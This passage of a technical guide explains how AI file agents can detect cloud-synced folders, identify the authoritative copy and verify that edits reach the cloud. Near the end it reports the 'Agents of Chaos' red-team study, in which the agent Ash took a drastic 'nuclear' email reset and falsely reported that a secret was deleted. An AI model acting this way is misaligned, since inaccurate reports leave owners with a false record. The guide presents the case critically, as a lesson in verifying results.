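The Apple engineer Kevin Elliott wrote in *Backing up dataless files* that checking this flag through `stat` works well for finding and skipping dataless files during a bulk operation. For downloading or managing the files, he recommended Apple's higher-level functions, which give a program more information about what is happening.

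The flag works for iCloud Drive only in macOS Sonoma (2023) and later. In earlier versions, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, iCloud replaced an evicted file with a hidden stub, so `MyDocument.extn` became `.MyDocument.extn.icloud`. The stub was usually under 200 bytes, and the Finder displayed it under the original name. In *Getting Ready for Dataless Files*, a developer reported before Sonoma that `stat` on an evicted file returned "no such file". On these earlier versions, an agent should look for the stub before it concludes that a document is missing.

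iCloud Drive also has a status that can identify downloaded files. The property `ubiquitousItemDownloadingStatus`, which The Eclectic Light Company's free utility Cirrus displays, has the value "Current" for a file that is on the disk and "NotDownloaded" for a dataless one. A local file outside iCloud should have no value. A few lines of Swift, Apple's programming language, can read it:

```
import Foundation
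let url = URL(fileURLWithPath: "/Users/ana/Documents/budget.xlsx")
let values = try url.resourceValues(
    forKeys: [.ubiquitousItemDownloadingStatusKey])
print(values.ubiquitousItemDownloadingStatus?.rawValue ?? "no status")
```

```
NSURLUbiquitousItemDownloadingStatusCurrent
```

This output would show that the budget is in iCloud Drive even though its path is an ordinary one and it isn't dataless.

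Disk usage provides another clue. When The Eclectic Light Company evicted a folder of iCloud files, its size on disk fell to under 100 KB, or just over 3 KB per file, while the files kept their nominal sizes. If `ls` lists 30 GB of files in a folder that takes up only a few megabytes on disk, the folder is probably full of placeholders. Compressed and sparse files can also take up less space than their nominal sizes, so disk usage alone does not identify a sync client.

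### Step 4: find out whether the client is running

The status number from the Cloud Files query shows what the client was doing. Microsoft defines 0 as disconnected, 1 as idle and 64 (`0x40`) as connection lost. The values 2, 4 and 8 mean the client is filling in names, metadata or content, and 16 and 32 mean it is syncing. Other codes indicate a terminated client or an error. According to Microsoft, a status lasts only as long as the client's connection to Windows, which ends when the client's process ends.

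None of these values specifically means "paused" or "signed out". An agent can also list the processes, but this only shows whether the program is open:

```
> Get-Process OneDrive, Dropbox, GoogleDriveFS -ErrorAction SilentlyContinue |
    Select-Object Name, Id

Name         Id
----         --
OneDrive  11284
```

On a Mac, `pgrep -fl "OneDrive|Dropbox|Google Drive"` lists any running processes that match those client names. To learn whether a client is paused or signed out, the agent usually needs to check the client's menu or ask the user.

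Closing or pausing a client only delays a deletion from propagating, so the result of this step affects only when that happens and how long the user has to stop it. The folder becomes local only if the user has unlinked the account. The agent should confirm this in the client's settings, because an unlinked client and a crashed one can look the same in a list of processes.

### Why a check can miss a synced file

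Windows can disguise placeholders from a program looking for them. Windows hides their reparse points because many programs mistake these for symbolic links and handle them badly. According to Microsoft, the disguise also hides the sparse and offline flags.

On Windows 10 version 1803 and later, a program can expose placeholders to its own process by calling `RtlSetProcessPlaceholderCompatibilityMode` with the value 2. A negative return value means the call failed. `RtlSetThreadPlaceholderCompatibilityMode` does the same for a single thread. An agent's tool should make one of these calls before it reads the flags.

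A downloaded file has no recall flag, even when placeholders are exposed, because all of its content is on the disk. *CloudFiles.ps1* uses the recall flags for their intended purpose, which is to find cloud-only files. An agent that used them to find *synced* files would miss the budget in the earlier example. A recall flag can show that a file is a placeholder, but a file without one may still be synced.

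Other clients may register nothing with Windows or macOS. Google's mirroring uses ordinary files in an ordinary folder, so the Cloud Files query may fail there. Cloud Files also supports only NTFS drives, so a client that syncs a folder on a USB drive in another format can't use it.

Syncthing is an open-source program that syncs folders directly between computers. *Syncthing*, a third-party guide to version 1.27.6, lists registry entries for starting the program, for its Windows wrapper SyncTrayzor, and for running Syncthing as a service. These entries can show that Syncthing is installed but not which folders it syncs. Syncthing normally puts a hidden marker called `.stfolder` in each synced folder, so an agent can look for that marker in the folder it is checking and in every folder above.

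The command-line tool rclone can be harder to find because it may run for a few minutes on a schedule and then exit. If a nightly `rclone sync` job makes a cloud copy match a local folder, a file that an agent deletes from the folder in the afternoon disappears from the cloud that night. rclone would not appear in the process list when the agent checked it that afternoon. The command may appear in the scheduled tasks, which `crontab -l` lists on Mac and Linux and `Get-ScheduledTask` lists on Windows.

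A disk connected to another computer can also mislead an agent. Elliott explains that macOS relies on each File Provider registering the folders it manages. If one Mac mounts another Mac's disk, the files can still be dataless, but the system can't match them to a provider. The same may happen over a network connection. The agent then finds placeholders in step 3 but no sync root in step 2. The sync client on the disk's own Mac may still propagate any deletions when that Mac starts up again.

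### What a sandbox or virtual machine hides

Some agents run their commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, or in a container, which isolates programs in a similar way. The user's folder appears there as a mount, which gives access to a folder on the real computer, called the host. These are the same files the sync client manages, so deleting one there also deletes it on the host.

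In Claude Cowork, users attach folders to a session. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, a guide for administrators of a related version of Claude Desktop, describes the same arrangement. The agent can read, create and change files anywhere in the attached folders, and it runs code on them inside a sandbox virtual machine. Unless an administrator restricts the choice, users can attach any folder their account can open, including folders in OneDrive or iCloud Drive.

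Administrators can limit users to certain locations. Anthropic enforces the limit on the resolved path, so a symbolic link can't lead out of an allowed folder, but this doesn't detect whether the folder is synced. For example, Anthropic gives `~/Documents/Claude` as a possible allowed location, which would be in iCloud Drive on a Mac that syncs Documents.

Anthropic's guide doesn't describe passing sync information into the virtual machine, so the limits described here are inferred from how these systems work. A Linux system inside a Windows computer has no Windows registry or Cloud Files API. Linux's `stat` has no field for `SF_DATALESS`. The agent also can't see the host's environment variables or processes, and a path like `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Work` might appear as `/mnt/work`. An agent could therefore run all four steps in the virtual machine, find no sign of a sync client, and still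 be working in a sync root.

Green Flag Digital, a marketing agency whose founder uses Cowork with Google Drive, describes the same arrangement in a post. The virtual machine treats the mounted folder as an ordinary directory, and the sync client on the host uploads the agent's changes like any others. The post gives few sources, but this part agrees with Anthropic's description.

Some evidence survives. The agent can see that the folder comes from the host:

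```
$ findmnt -T /mnt/work
TARGET    SOURCE FSTYPE   OPTIONS
/mnt/work work   virtiofs rw,relatime
```

`virtiofs` shares a host's folders with a virtual machine. It preserves file names, so a `.gdoc` file or an `.stfolder` marker is still a useful clue inside the virtual machine. But confirming whether a sync client manages the folder requires running the checks on the host. The desktop application could run them when the user attaches the folder and pass the result to the agent. If it doesn't, the agent can give the user the commands to run, or ask where the folder is and whether anything syncs it.

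Windows Subsystem for Linux is less isolated because Linux commands there can normally start Windows programs. An agent working in `/mnt/c/Work` can convert the path with `wslpath -w` and run the registry query through `reg.exe`.

According to Anthropic's guide, the agent's file tools on Windows can reach a network drive that the user has attached, but its shell commands can't. A check run in the shell will therefore fail even though the agent can still change the files. On a Mac, Claude Desktop currently treats network drives under `/Volumes` as local folders.

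### When the checks disagree

The checks often give different answers, and in most cases the difference has an ordinary explanation.

| What the agent finds | Likely explanation | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A sync root, but no flags on the file | The file is fully downloaded | Synced |
| A sync root, but no running client | The client is closed, or the registry entry is left over from an old client | Synced, unless the user confirms that the account is unlinked |
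| A placeholder, but no sync root | The agent could not identify the client, or the disk belongs to another computer | Synced |
| Failed or blocked checks | The agent lacks permission or is in a sandbox | Treat as synced until someone checks on the host |
| Nothing, with all checks completed on the host | The folder is local, or an unregistered tool syncs it | Probably local; ask about other sync tools before deleting anything irreplaceable |

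When the answers conflict, the agent should treat the path as synced. If it mistakes a synced folder for a local one, it can delete the cloud copy and everyone else's copies, and the other users of a shared folder may not notice until the retention window has closed. Mistaking a local folder for a synced one only leads it to ask an unnecessary question or look for an eviction command that doesn't exist.

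## How to find out which copy is authoritative

An agent that knows a path is synced still has to work out which copy of a document is authoritative, because people rarely keep only one. *Life and Times of Files and Information* (Jensen, Lonsdale and colleagues, 2010) describes how members of a group write a presentation by emailing drafts to each other, and how the work may split into branches that somebody merges later. In *Which Version is This?*, Karlson, Smith and Lee (2011) use the word "versionset" for all the files that make up a person's idea of one document. They tested software that tracked copies and concluded that a program can work out which files belong to a versionset. An agent also has to work out which of those files to edit or keep.

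### Two meanings of "authoritative"

The authoritative copy can mean the one whose state the sync client will apply to the others when it next syncs, or the one that people treat as the document. These are usually the same file, but not always.

Suppose a team keeps `policy.docx` in a shared Dropbox folder, and an agent deletes it from one member's laptop while the laptop is offline. If nobody else has changed the file, the Dropbox client deletes the cloud copy when the laptop reconnects, even though the rest of the team still treats that copy as the policy.

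The two senses can also differ when nobody deletes anything. A company might sign a contract as a PDF and send it by email, while the Word draft stays in OneDrive. OneDrive keeps the draft identical on every synced computer, but the authoritative copy of the contract is the emailed PDF.

An agent needs to know the technical sense to predict what the client will do to the files, and the social sense to determine which file has to survive.

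### Why neither side is always the master

A one-way sync tool always treats the same side as authoritative. For example, `rclone sync` makes the destination match the source. In two-way sync, the authoritative side can change, because the client applies changes from whichever side has changed since the last sync. If Ana edits a file on her laptop on Monday, the client uploads her version to the cloud, and when Ben edits it on the website on Tuesday, the client downloads his version to her laptop.

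The rule "the cloud has the original" fails when the computer has changes that the sync client hasn't uploaded. If Ana works on a report during a flight, her laptop has the only copy of that work until the upload finishes. An agent that treats the cloud version as the original and replaces her file with it destroys the work.

Unsynced changes can also be in places that look disposable, such as Google Drive's streaming cache or the old mirrored folder that remains after a user switches to streaming. Google warns that deleting the mirrored folder before the uploads finish loses the files that had not synced. A fault in version 84 of the client also caused users to lose unsynced local files, and version 85.0.13.0 added a way to recover them.

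Pausing sync makes it harder to tell which copy is authoritative. During a pause, Google stops syncing mirrored folders both to and from the cloud, so after a week the computer and the cloud may each have edits that the other lacks.

### Six tests, in order

The first test comes before the others because unsynced changes make the cloud's information out of date. The first three tests mostly concern the technical sense of "authoritative", and the others the social sense.

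| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sync status | Whether the computer has changes that the cloud lacks | Whether anybody uses the file |
| 2. Cloud identifier and revision | Whether two paths lead to the same cloud file, and whether that file has changed since an earlier check | Which of two separate files people use |
| 3. Content hash | Whether two copies are identical | Which of two different copies is newer or better |
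| 4. Last modifier | Whose account made the latest change | Whether the change mattered |
| 5. Other people's edits | Which copy a group is working on | Much about a private or finished document |
| 6. What would regenerate the file | Whether the file is the output of something else | Whether someone has since edited the output by hand |

If a file's status is "pending" or "paused", the agent should leave the local copy alone until the upload finishes. An "in sync" status is less reliable, since Hughes and colleagues found that clients sometimes showed it wrongly. Comparing hashes is a useful second check.

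### Identifiers and revisions

Each service gives a cloud file an identifier and some kind of revision tag, which a program can request without downloading the file. The names below come from Google's *REST Resource*, Dropbox's *FileMetadata* and Microsoft, except OneDrive's hash, which comes from rclone's *Microsoft OneDrive*. iCloud Drive doesn't seem to offer a comparable interface, so an agent depends more on the local status and the user there.

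| Service | Identifier | Revision | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | `id` | `version`, and `headRevisionId` for uploaded files | `md5Checksum`, `sha1Checksum` or `sha256Checksum`, for uploaded files |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | `id` | `eTag` for content and metadata, `cTag` for content | QuickXorHash |
| Dropbox | `id` | `rev` | `content_hash` |

"Uploaded files" here means files with binary content, such as .xlsx workbooks and photographs. A Google Sheet has no content hash and no `headRevisionId`.

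Google Drive allows duplicate names, even in one folder, so two files with the same name are separate files if their identifiers differ. A pointer file contains the identifier of its online document, so an agent can match the pointer to the document without guessing from the name.

A revision tag is most useful for comparing a file with earlier versions of itself. An agent can note the tag before it starts work and check it again before saving. If the tag has changed, someone else may have edited the file. The tag can't show which of two different files is more up to date. Google's `version` number rises with every change on the server, including changes users can't see, so a file at version 300 isn't necessarily more current than one at version 40.

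Microsoft's `cTag` should change only when a file's content does. A reply in *Unchanged file is also included in graph delta api*, a Microsoft forum thread, confirms this and adds that background updates can change the `eTag`. But Lan (2023), in *Please clarify, is the current change in the Drive Item fields correct?*, reported that the `cTag` changed after every operation in a test, including renaming. Sharma (2025), in *While reading a file from sharepoint using graph api endpoint*, reported that a file's bytes changed but its `cTag` did not. These are individual reports, but they justify checking the content before relying on a `cTag`.

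### Comparing content

If two copies have the same hash, they have the same content, and the agent doesn't need to decide which text is better. They may still be separate files with different roles. To compare a local file with the cloud, the agent has to use the service's own method. Dropbox's *Content Hash* explains that Dropbox splits a file into blocks of 4 MB, computes the SHA-256 hash of each block, joins the results and hashes them again. In Python:

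```
import hashlib

def dropbox_hash(path):
    joined = b""
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        while block := f.read(4 * 1024 * 1024):
            joined += hashlib.sha256(block).digest()
    return hashlib.sha256(joined).hexdigest()
```

An ordinary SHA-256 command gives a different hash from Dropbox's, even for a small file, because Dropbox hashes the result a second time. An agent that compared the two hashes would wrongly conclude that identical copies differ.

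Computing a hash reads the whole file, so the agent should skip placeholders, which have no local content to compare.

A different hash doesn't always mean that someone edited the file. According to rclone's documentation, SharePoint silently modifies some uploaded files, mainly Office documents, which changes their size and hash. Sharma uploaded the same Word document twice and found that its SHA-256 hash had changed. A Word file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. Only three of these files differed, all of which hold document properties, and the text was unchanged. A Microsoft moderator attributed this to property promotion, in which SharePoint copies values from a document into the columns of its library.

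According to rclone, SharePoint can modify files on upload but OneDrive doesn't, and Microsoft's *OneDrive sizes and dates don't match* also says that OneDrive doesn't modify them. For Office files from SharePoint, an agent should compare the text inside the documents before treating them as different versions.

An iPhone Live Photo combines a still image with a short video. According to rclone's documentation, OneDrive stores both, but the .heic file downloaded from its website contains only the still image. Anyone who deleted the cloud file because they had a downloaded copy would lose the video.

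### Who edits the file, and what could recreate it

For the fourth test, Microsoft records the user, device and application that last modified a file. Google names the last user to modify it, but only if that person was signed in. An agent that works through Ana's account will probably appear as Ana, so "last modified by Ana" may refer to the agent's own change an hour earlier. The latest change may also be trivial. On OneDrive, for example, changing only a file's modification time creates a new version.

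The fifth test therefore looks at edits over several weeks. Microsoft's interface can list a file's earlier versions and recent activity. If three colleagues have edited an online spreadsheet this month and nobody has touched the Excel file it came from, the group is using the online one. Links in recent emails and meeting invitations are also good evidence, if the agent has permission to read them. This is the best test of which copy is authoritative in the social sense, but it doesn't work for a private diary or a signed contract that nobody should edit.

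The last test is whether the file could be recreated from another file. The agent should work this out without deleting anything. A PDF exported from a Word document, or a chart that a script draws from a spreadsheet, can be recreated from its source. Changes belong in the source, because the next export or script run will overwrite any edits to the output.

If an agent deletes a synced file, the client will normally delete the cloud copy too, so the agent can't count on the cloud to restore it. If nothing would recreate the file, the agent should treat it as an original, even if it is called `temp2.xlsx`.

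### Why dates and names are weak evidence

The newest modification time doesn't reliably identify the authoritative copy, because a program can set that time to anything. Dropbox's server stores the time the desktop client sends without checking it, and Dropbox tells developers to use it only for display, not to decide whether a file has changed. Google and Microsoft also let programs set modification times.

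A browser also usually gives a downloaded file the time of the download, so a year-old attachment can look like today's work. A folder's date is even less useful because, according to Microsoft, it shows when the folder itself was created or changed, not when something inside it changed. Claude relied partly on folder dates when it mislabelled the two OneDrive caches in cmdaltr's account.

A file's name reflects what somebody intended when they saved it. People continue to edit documents called "final", and a browser adds "(1)" only because the folder already had a file with that name. Dates and names can help an agent find candidates, but it should not rely on either to decide which copy is authoritative.

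### What a conflict copy means

A conflict copy is an extra file that a sync client creates when it can't combine two versions. It may contain the most recent work, but an agent tidying a folder might delete it because it looks like a leftover duplicate.

Dropbox's *What's a conflicted copy?* explains that Dropbox labels a conflicted copy by adding the editor's username, the words "conflicted copy" and the date to the file's name. Conflicted copies can appear when two people edit a file at once, when one of them works offline, or when an application with auto-save leaves the file open on another computer. The last version saved always becomes the conflicted copy, so the file with the normal name was saved earlier, though the later save may be only an auto-save.

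OneDrive adds the computer's name instead. In an example from the University of Windsor's *Known Issue*, `MyFile.txt` gets a second version named `MyFile-ComputerName.txt`. For Office files, OneDrive lets the user merge the changes or keep both copies by default, according to SharePoint Maven's *How OneDrive sync resolves sync conflicts*, a consultant's blog post. Another setting always keeps both and renames the copy on the user's computer, so the renamed file contains that computer's edits.

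A duplicate file's name doesn't prove that two people made different edits. Microsoft's *Duplicate files in OneDrive* suggests refreshing the computer's saved credentials when these duplicates appear. The University of Michigan notes that syncing errors can also produce conflicted copies in Dropbox.

An agent should compare the two files' hashes first. If they match, the second file adds no content. If they differ, someone has to compare the files and merge the changes before deleting either. For a conflicted folder, Michigan advises moving anything that exists only there into the original folder, then deleting the conflicted one. Conflict copies are inside the sync root, so the client syncs their deletion too.

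### Four versions of a budget

In this constructed example, Ana asks an agent on the morning of 6 October 2026 to change the travel figure in "the budget". The agent finds four files she could mean. Hashes are shortened to the first six characters of each file's SHA-256.

| Version | Location | Modified | Hash | Revision | Last modified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel file | `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents\budget.xlsx` | 3 September, 16:20 | `7c41a9` | Version 4 | Ana |
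| Email attachment | `C:\Users\Ana\Downloads\budget (1).xlsx` | 5 October, 09:12 | `7c41a9` | None | Unknown |
| Google Sheet | Online, with the pointer `G:\My Drive\Budget.gsheet` | 5 October, 17:48 | None | Version 212 | Ben |
| Agent's output | `C:\Users\Ana\agent-output\budget_final.xlsx` | 6 October, 08:30 | `e09b52` | None | The agent |

If the agent went by date or name, it would choose its own output, which is the newest file and has "final" in its name. It would reach a different answer by applying the six tests.

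1. **Sync status.** OneDrive reports that the Excel file is in sync, and its local QuickXorHash matches the cloud's. Google Drive has no uploads waiting. The attachment and the output are outside every sync root.
2. **Identifier and revision.** The pointer contains the Sheet's identifier, so they are one document. The Excel file is a separate file on another service, and no client will ever make it match the Sheet. The agent's log shows that it exported the Sheet on 2 October, at version 187. The Sheet has changed since then.
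3. **Content hash.** The attachment is identical to the Excel file, so it contains September's figures despite its October date. The Sheet has no hash, so the agent exports it again and compares the cells with its own output. Three figures are different.
4. **Last modifier.** Ben changed the Sheet the previous evening. His edits account for the three figures.
5. **Other people's edits.** Ana created the Sheet from the Excel file on 4 September. She, Ben and a third colleague have edited it most weeks since, and nobody has edited the Excel file.
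6. **What would regenerate it.** The agent's script built the output that morning from the export of 2 October, and it can build another from a new export. Nothing would regenerate the Sheet.

The Google Sheet is the authoritative copy. Ana's new travel figure belongs there, and the agent should then run its script on a new export. The Excel file is still useful as a record of the budget before the group started changing it. Its local and cloud copies match, so the next sync won't change either one.

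This verdict might have been different if OneDrive had shown the Excel file as waiting to upload, with a local hash that didn't match the cloud's. Ana would then have changed the file recently, perhaps offline, and her laptop might have figures that exist nowhere else. But she might already have copied them into the Sheet, or she might have opened the wrong file. The agent couldn't tell from the metadata which of these had happened.

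### When only the user can answer

Sometimes the files don't show which copy is authoritative. If both copies have been edited since they separated, neither contains everything, and someone who knows the work has to decide what to merge. If one person has two drafts of a letter, there are no colleagues' edits to show which one is in use. People also make decisions in meetings and phone calls that the files don't record. For example, a team may have agreed to freeze last month's budget because the bank has approved it, in which case the most actively edited copy is the wrong one to send.

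The agent may also lack access to the evidence. For example, it might see the pointer to a Google Sheet but lack permission to view the Sheet's history. It shouldn't then treat the Excel file as authoritative just because it can open that copy.

A question is more useful if it includes what the agent has found, so that the user doesn't have to investigate. For the budget, the agent could ask, "Ben edited the Google Sheet last night, but your Excel file has changes that haven't uploaded. Which one should I update, and do you need the changes from the other?"

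## When editing or deleting a local copy changes nothing

An agent that knows which document is authoritative can still change a different file. It edits or deletes a local file, the command succeeds, and the agent reports that the work is done, but the document everyone uses stays the same. Sometimes the local file is a stale copy that no longer syncs with the authoritative one. In other cases it is in a working sync root, but the client isn't currently uploading changes.

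People may not notice for weeks, because nothing disappears. Meanwhile, a colleague may send out the uncorrected contract, or the owner may think a confidential file is gone when it is still online.

### The old folder after Google Drive switches to streaming

When a user switches My Drive from mirroring to streaming, the files move to a virtual drive and the old folder stops syncing. Google tells users to let all uploads finish, make the switch, close Drive for desktop and then delete the old folder by hand. A user who skips the last step keeps a full set of real files at the old path, which may still be in an agent's notes or scripts. If Ana switched in August and her agent kept updating `C:\Users\Ana\My Drive\sales.xlsx` every Friday, the updates would succeed, but the workbook in the cloud would still have August's figures.

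When the old folder has stopped syncing, the same files appear both there and on the virtual drive. The virtual drive also exists in mirroring mode, where it shows the shared drives and a shortcut to the mirrored folder, so its presence alone doesn't mean the folder is stale. The folder still syncs if My Drive on the virtual drive is only a shortcut to it, but is probably stale if My Drive there contains the files themselves. The "My Drive syncing options" in the program's preferences show which mode is on.

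A mirrored folder can lose its connection in other ways too. According to Google's guide for administrators, if an administrator stops allowing Drive for desktop, the mirrored files stay on people's computers but no longer sync. Renaming the folder also disconnects it. Drive for desktop then shows a notification with a "Locate" button, and Google instructs the user to click it and select the renamed folder. An agent that renames "My Drive" while tidying a home folder could disconnect it this way and, working from a shell, would not see the notification.

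Changes made in a stale folder can also reach the cloud later. If the user returns to mirroring and selects the old folder, Google Drive keeps both versions of any file whose content differs from the cloud copy, and uploads any file the cloud lacks. An agent's forgotten edits could then appear as second versions of documents that people have since revised, and files that colleagues had deleted from the cloud could return.

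### A client that is paused, signed out or over quota

While syncing is paused, the agent's change stays on the computer. According to Dropbox's *How to pause and resume file syncing*, a user can pause for 30 minutes, for an hour, until tomorrow or indefinitely, and pausing one account also pauses any others connected to that computer. Changes to a shared folder don't reach the other members during the pause. When syncing resumes, all changes, including deletions, take effect everywhere, and Dropbox has no command to undo a particular sync.

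Most signs of a stopped client are icons or messages on the desktop. The OneDrive entries below come from Microsoft's guide to the icons and its page *My OneDrive says it's full*. The message about a full Dropbox account comes from Dropbox's help page on storage limits, updated in August 2026.

| Client and state | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| OneDrive, paused | A pause symbol on the cloud icon |
| OneDrive, signed out or not fully set up | A grey cloud, with a line through it on Windows |
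| OneDrive, over quota | A cloud with a red circle and a white minus sign |
| OneDrive, unable to sync one file or folder | A red circle with a white cross |
| OneDrive, file type blocked by an administrator | A grey circle with a flat bar |
| Dropbox, paused | A pause button on the icon, and text such as "File sync and backups paused until 3:22 PM" |
| Dropbox, over quota | "Your account is full and has stopped syncing" |
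| Google Drive, paused | A "Resume syncing" command in the settings menu |
| Google Drive, signed out while streaming | Files that opened offline before may no longer open |

An agent without access to the screen can check the file's revision in the cloud before and after its edit. If the revision hasn't changed after a few minutes, the edit probably hasn't reached the cloud. The agent can't tell from this which of these states is responsible, so it should ask the user to look at the icon. It shouldn't make the edit again, because the first one may still be waiting to upload.

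When a personal OneDrive account is over its storage limit, Microsoft makes the existing files read-only, but users can still download or delete them. An agent that finds its edits aren't reaching the cloud would therefore be wrong to assume that deletions are harmless too.

Dropbox stops syncing when an account is full, so deleting local files may not free any space. In *I've deleted all of my files on the desktop app*, Goochman, a Mac user on the free plan, was still over quota after the deletion. A Dropbox community manager replied that the account appeared to hold 2.65 GB against a limit of 2 GB, which can pause syncing, and advised deleting or moving large files on the website. The deletions had probably never synced from the Mac to Dropbox. But the manager also suggested leaving unneeded shared folders, which may have taken up some of the space.

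When a full account stops syncing, new work can also be left without any history in the cloud. In *My Dropbox account went over-quota, while syncing*, the user nat_b1 reported finding folders empty after reaching the storage limit. A reply explained that new files and edits wouldn't have synced while the account was over quota, so Dropbox would have no earlier versions to restore. An agent working in a full account should keep a copy of its output outside the Dropbox folder.

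A client can also miss a change while appearing to work normally. In *iOS*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer describes an iPad app that saves a text file to Google Drive through Apple's file system. When the app later overwrote the file, the version in Google Drive didn't update, and the app's save command gave no useful warning. Saving did work after the app had opened the file. This is one developer's report about a tablet, but an agent's tools could run into a similar fault.

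### Google pointer files: deleting and editing

Deleting a pointer file such as `Budget.gsheet` differs from editing it, because a deletion inside the Google Drive folder can also remove the real document. According to Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions*, when a user moves an item they own to the computer's trash, it also goes to the trash in Drive on the web, and Google permanently deletes it after 30 days. An agent shouldn't assume a pointer file is safe to delete just because it is small.

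The third-party sync client odrive, which connects to several cloud services, can't delete Google documents. When a user tries, the program reports an error and puts the pointer back, according to a reply in *A Google Slides doc is not synching* on odrive's forum. The same reply describes pointers that had no matching files in Google Drive and had probably come from somewhere else. An agent could delete one of those and truthfully report success without changing any online document.

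Editing the pointer as a text file doesn't change the online document and may break the link. Moving the pointer doesn't move the document either. Icons8's *It's OK! I made a copy of it* describes how its writer, assuming these files were like Word documents, moved a team's files out of Google Drive to local storage, which caused "a lot of heartache".

The usual workaround is to export a Google document to a standard format such as .docx before giving it to the agent. Hunter describes doing this in *I Use Google Drive as My Primary File System*, after finding that Claude Cowork couldn't edit a .gdoc file through the file system. The agent can edit the .docx file normally, and Google Drive uploads the result if it is in a synced folder. But the original Google document doesn't change, and anyone who has it open still sees the old text.

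To check the result, an agent can note the pointer's identifier before the change, then use it to find the document on the web or through Google's API. After an edit, the new sentence should appear in the online document. After a deletion, the document should be in the trash, or still in its usual place if the agent only meant to remove a stray pointer.

### Connectors that can read but not write

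A connector lets an AI model access files in a cloud service without going through a folder on the computer. Some connectors can download a document but can't save it back, so the agent puts its work in a new file.

This happened with Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365. danny_grasso (2026) started the thread *Cowork (Frontier) OneDrive/SharePoint document read errors* on 12 April 2026 to report that the agent couldn't read Word documents in SharePoint or OneDrive. Its file-reading tool kept failing with the error "auth expired", though it worked when people attached the files by hand.

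Another user replied that reading worked well, but that the agent had produced a new file in an output folder. The agent told the user that it could add the comments they wanted but "wasn't able to overwrite the original file in your OneDrive". When the user asked why, the agent explained that its SharePoint and OneDrive tools were read-only. It also had a general command for Microsoft's Graph API, but that command accepted only JSON, a text format, so it couldn't upload a Word file. The commented document stayed in the output folder, and the agent suggested that the user upload it.

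danny_grasso later found that reading had started to work, apparently because Microsoft had released a fix. The agent still couldn't upload its file to SharePoint. The explanation of the tools is the agent's own, and the thread contains no confirmation from Microsoft, but two users saw the same result. Microsoft may also have changed the tools since.

The agent in this thread told the user what it had failed to do. If it had reported only that it had added the comments, that would have been true only of the copy, not of the document the user's colleagues would open. The output folder was in OneDrive, at least for danny_grasso, so the copy could show a normal "in sync" icon while the original had no comments. A second file, often with a similar name, in a folder called something like "output" or "Downloads" is a sign that the edits went to a copy. The original's version history on the website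 shows whether it changed.

An agent that can't write to the original should tell the user which file it changed and where that file is. A message such as "I added 12 comments to a copy in the Output folder; the document in SharePoint is unchanged" gives the user enough information to finish the task.

### When the agent reads an old version

Sometimes an agent works from old text because its reading tool returns the wrong version. A user reported this in *Cloud agents*, an August 2026 thread on Cursor's forum. Cursor's cloud agents run on remote machines and work on code in Git, a version control system that keeps separate lines of work called branches. The user launched agents on one branch, but for roughly the first 5 to 15 seconds their file-reading tool returned files from the project's default branch. The tool showed no error message, and the text looked normal.

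To demonstrate this, the user changed the first line of `README.md` on a new branch and added `probe-marker.md`, which didn't exist on the default branch. They then told an agent to read both files immediately, check them in the terminal, and read them again. At first, the reading tool returned the old README and couldn't find `probe-marker.md`. Seconds later, the terminal showed the correct version of both files, and from then on the reading tool did too. The user saw the fault in four such tests and once in real work.

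In the real case, four agents started within nine seconds to review the same change. Two read the current version of their instructions, and the other two read a version that predated an update made 38 minutes earlier. Every later check showed the correct file, which made the cause hard to find. An agent that edited an old version and saved the whole file could also overwrite newer text, though the user didn't report that.

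Cursor's staff first suggested running a terminal command before reading any files. This worked in one test but failed in a later one, because the command could run before the machine had finished switching branches. Staff acknowledged that running a single command was unreliable, and later changed the reading tool to wait for the switch. They asked the user to test it again, but the thread contains no result. Definitions of helper agents still load at the start of a session, so they can come from the old version.

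No sync client was involved, but the case shows that checking one tool against another can fail when both are reading the old files. The agent needs an expected value from outside the machine, such as the identifier of the commit (a saved version in Git) that the user asked it to work on. If `git rev-parse HEAD` prints a different identifier, the agent isn't yet looking at the right files.

### The email that stayed on the server

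An agent can also destroy its own access to something and report that the thing itself is gone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in a group of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine, and they used Proton Mail email accounts.

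A researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent she didn't own, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. It offered other solutions and, when she kept pressing, mentioned resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved the reset, and approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm.

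Ash then reported that the account reset was complete and claimed that the secret was gone. It had deleted the email setup on its own machine, which cut off its access to its mail but didn't affect the mailbox on Proton's website, where its owner could still see the message. The owner had to reinstall the email software by hand. The next day, Ash claimed that "Nuclear options work" in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

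Shapira and colleagues count this among several cases in which an agent's report didn't match what it had done. They point out that such a report creates a false record, on which people and other programs may base later decisions. They set out to show that failures like this can happen, not to measure how often they do. The missing deletion tool made this one more likely. The owner discovered the truth by checking the mailbox on the website, which didn't depend on the software Ash had reset.

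### Reading the result back through a second route

After changing the local copy of a synced file, the agent should check the cloud copy on the service's website or through its API. Reading the file again with another program on the same computer isn't enough. An editor and `cat` both read the local disk, so they will show the same contents even if the sync client has been paused for a week.

| What the agent did | Second route | What should be true |
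|---|---|---|
| Edited a file in a sync root | The service's API or website | The revision has changed, and the cloud's hash matches the local file's |
| Deleted a file in a sync root, intending to delete it everywhere | The API, using the file's identifier, or the trash on the website | The file is in the trash or no longer exists |
| Changed a Google document through a connector | The document in a browser | The new text is there |
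| Deleted an email with a local program | The provider's website | The message is no longer in the mailbox |

After an agent deletes a local file, looking up the cloud copy by its identifier is more reliable than looking it up by its path. If someone has moved the file in the cloud, an agent that checks the old path will find nothing there and wrongly conclude that it deleted the document.

This Python example compares a Dropbox file's revision before and after an edit, then compares the hashes. It uses an authorized connection called `dbx` and the `dropbox_hash` function given earlier:

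```
cloud_path = "/Work/plan.docx"
local_path = r"C:\Users\Ana\Dropbox\Work\plan.docx"

before = dbx.files_get_metadata(cloud_path).rev

# Edit the local file here, then wait for the upload.

after = dbx.files_get_metadata(cloud_path)
print("new revision:", after.rev != before)
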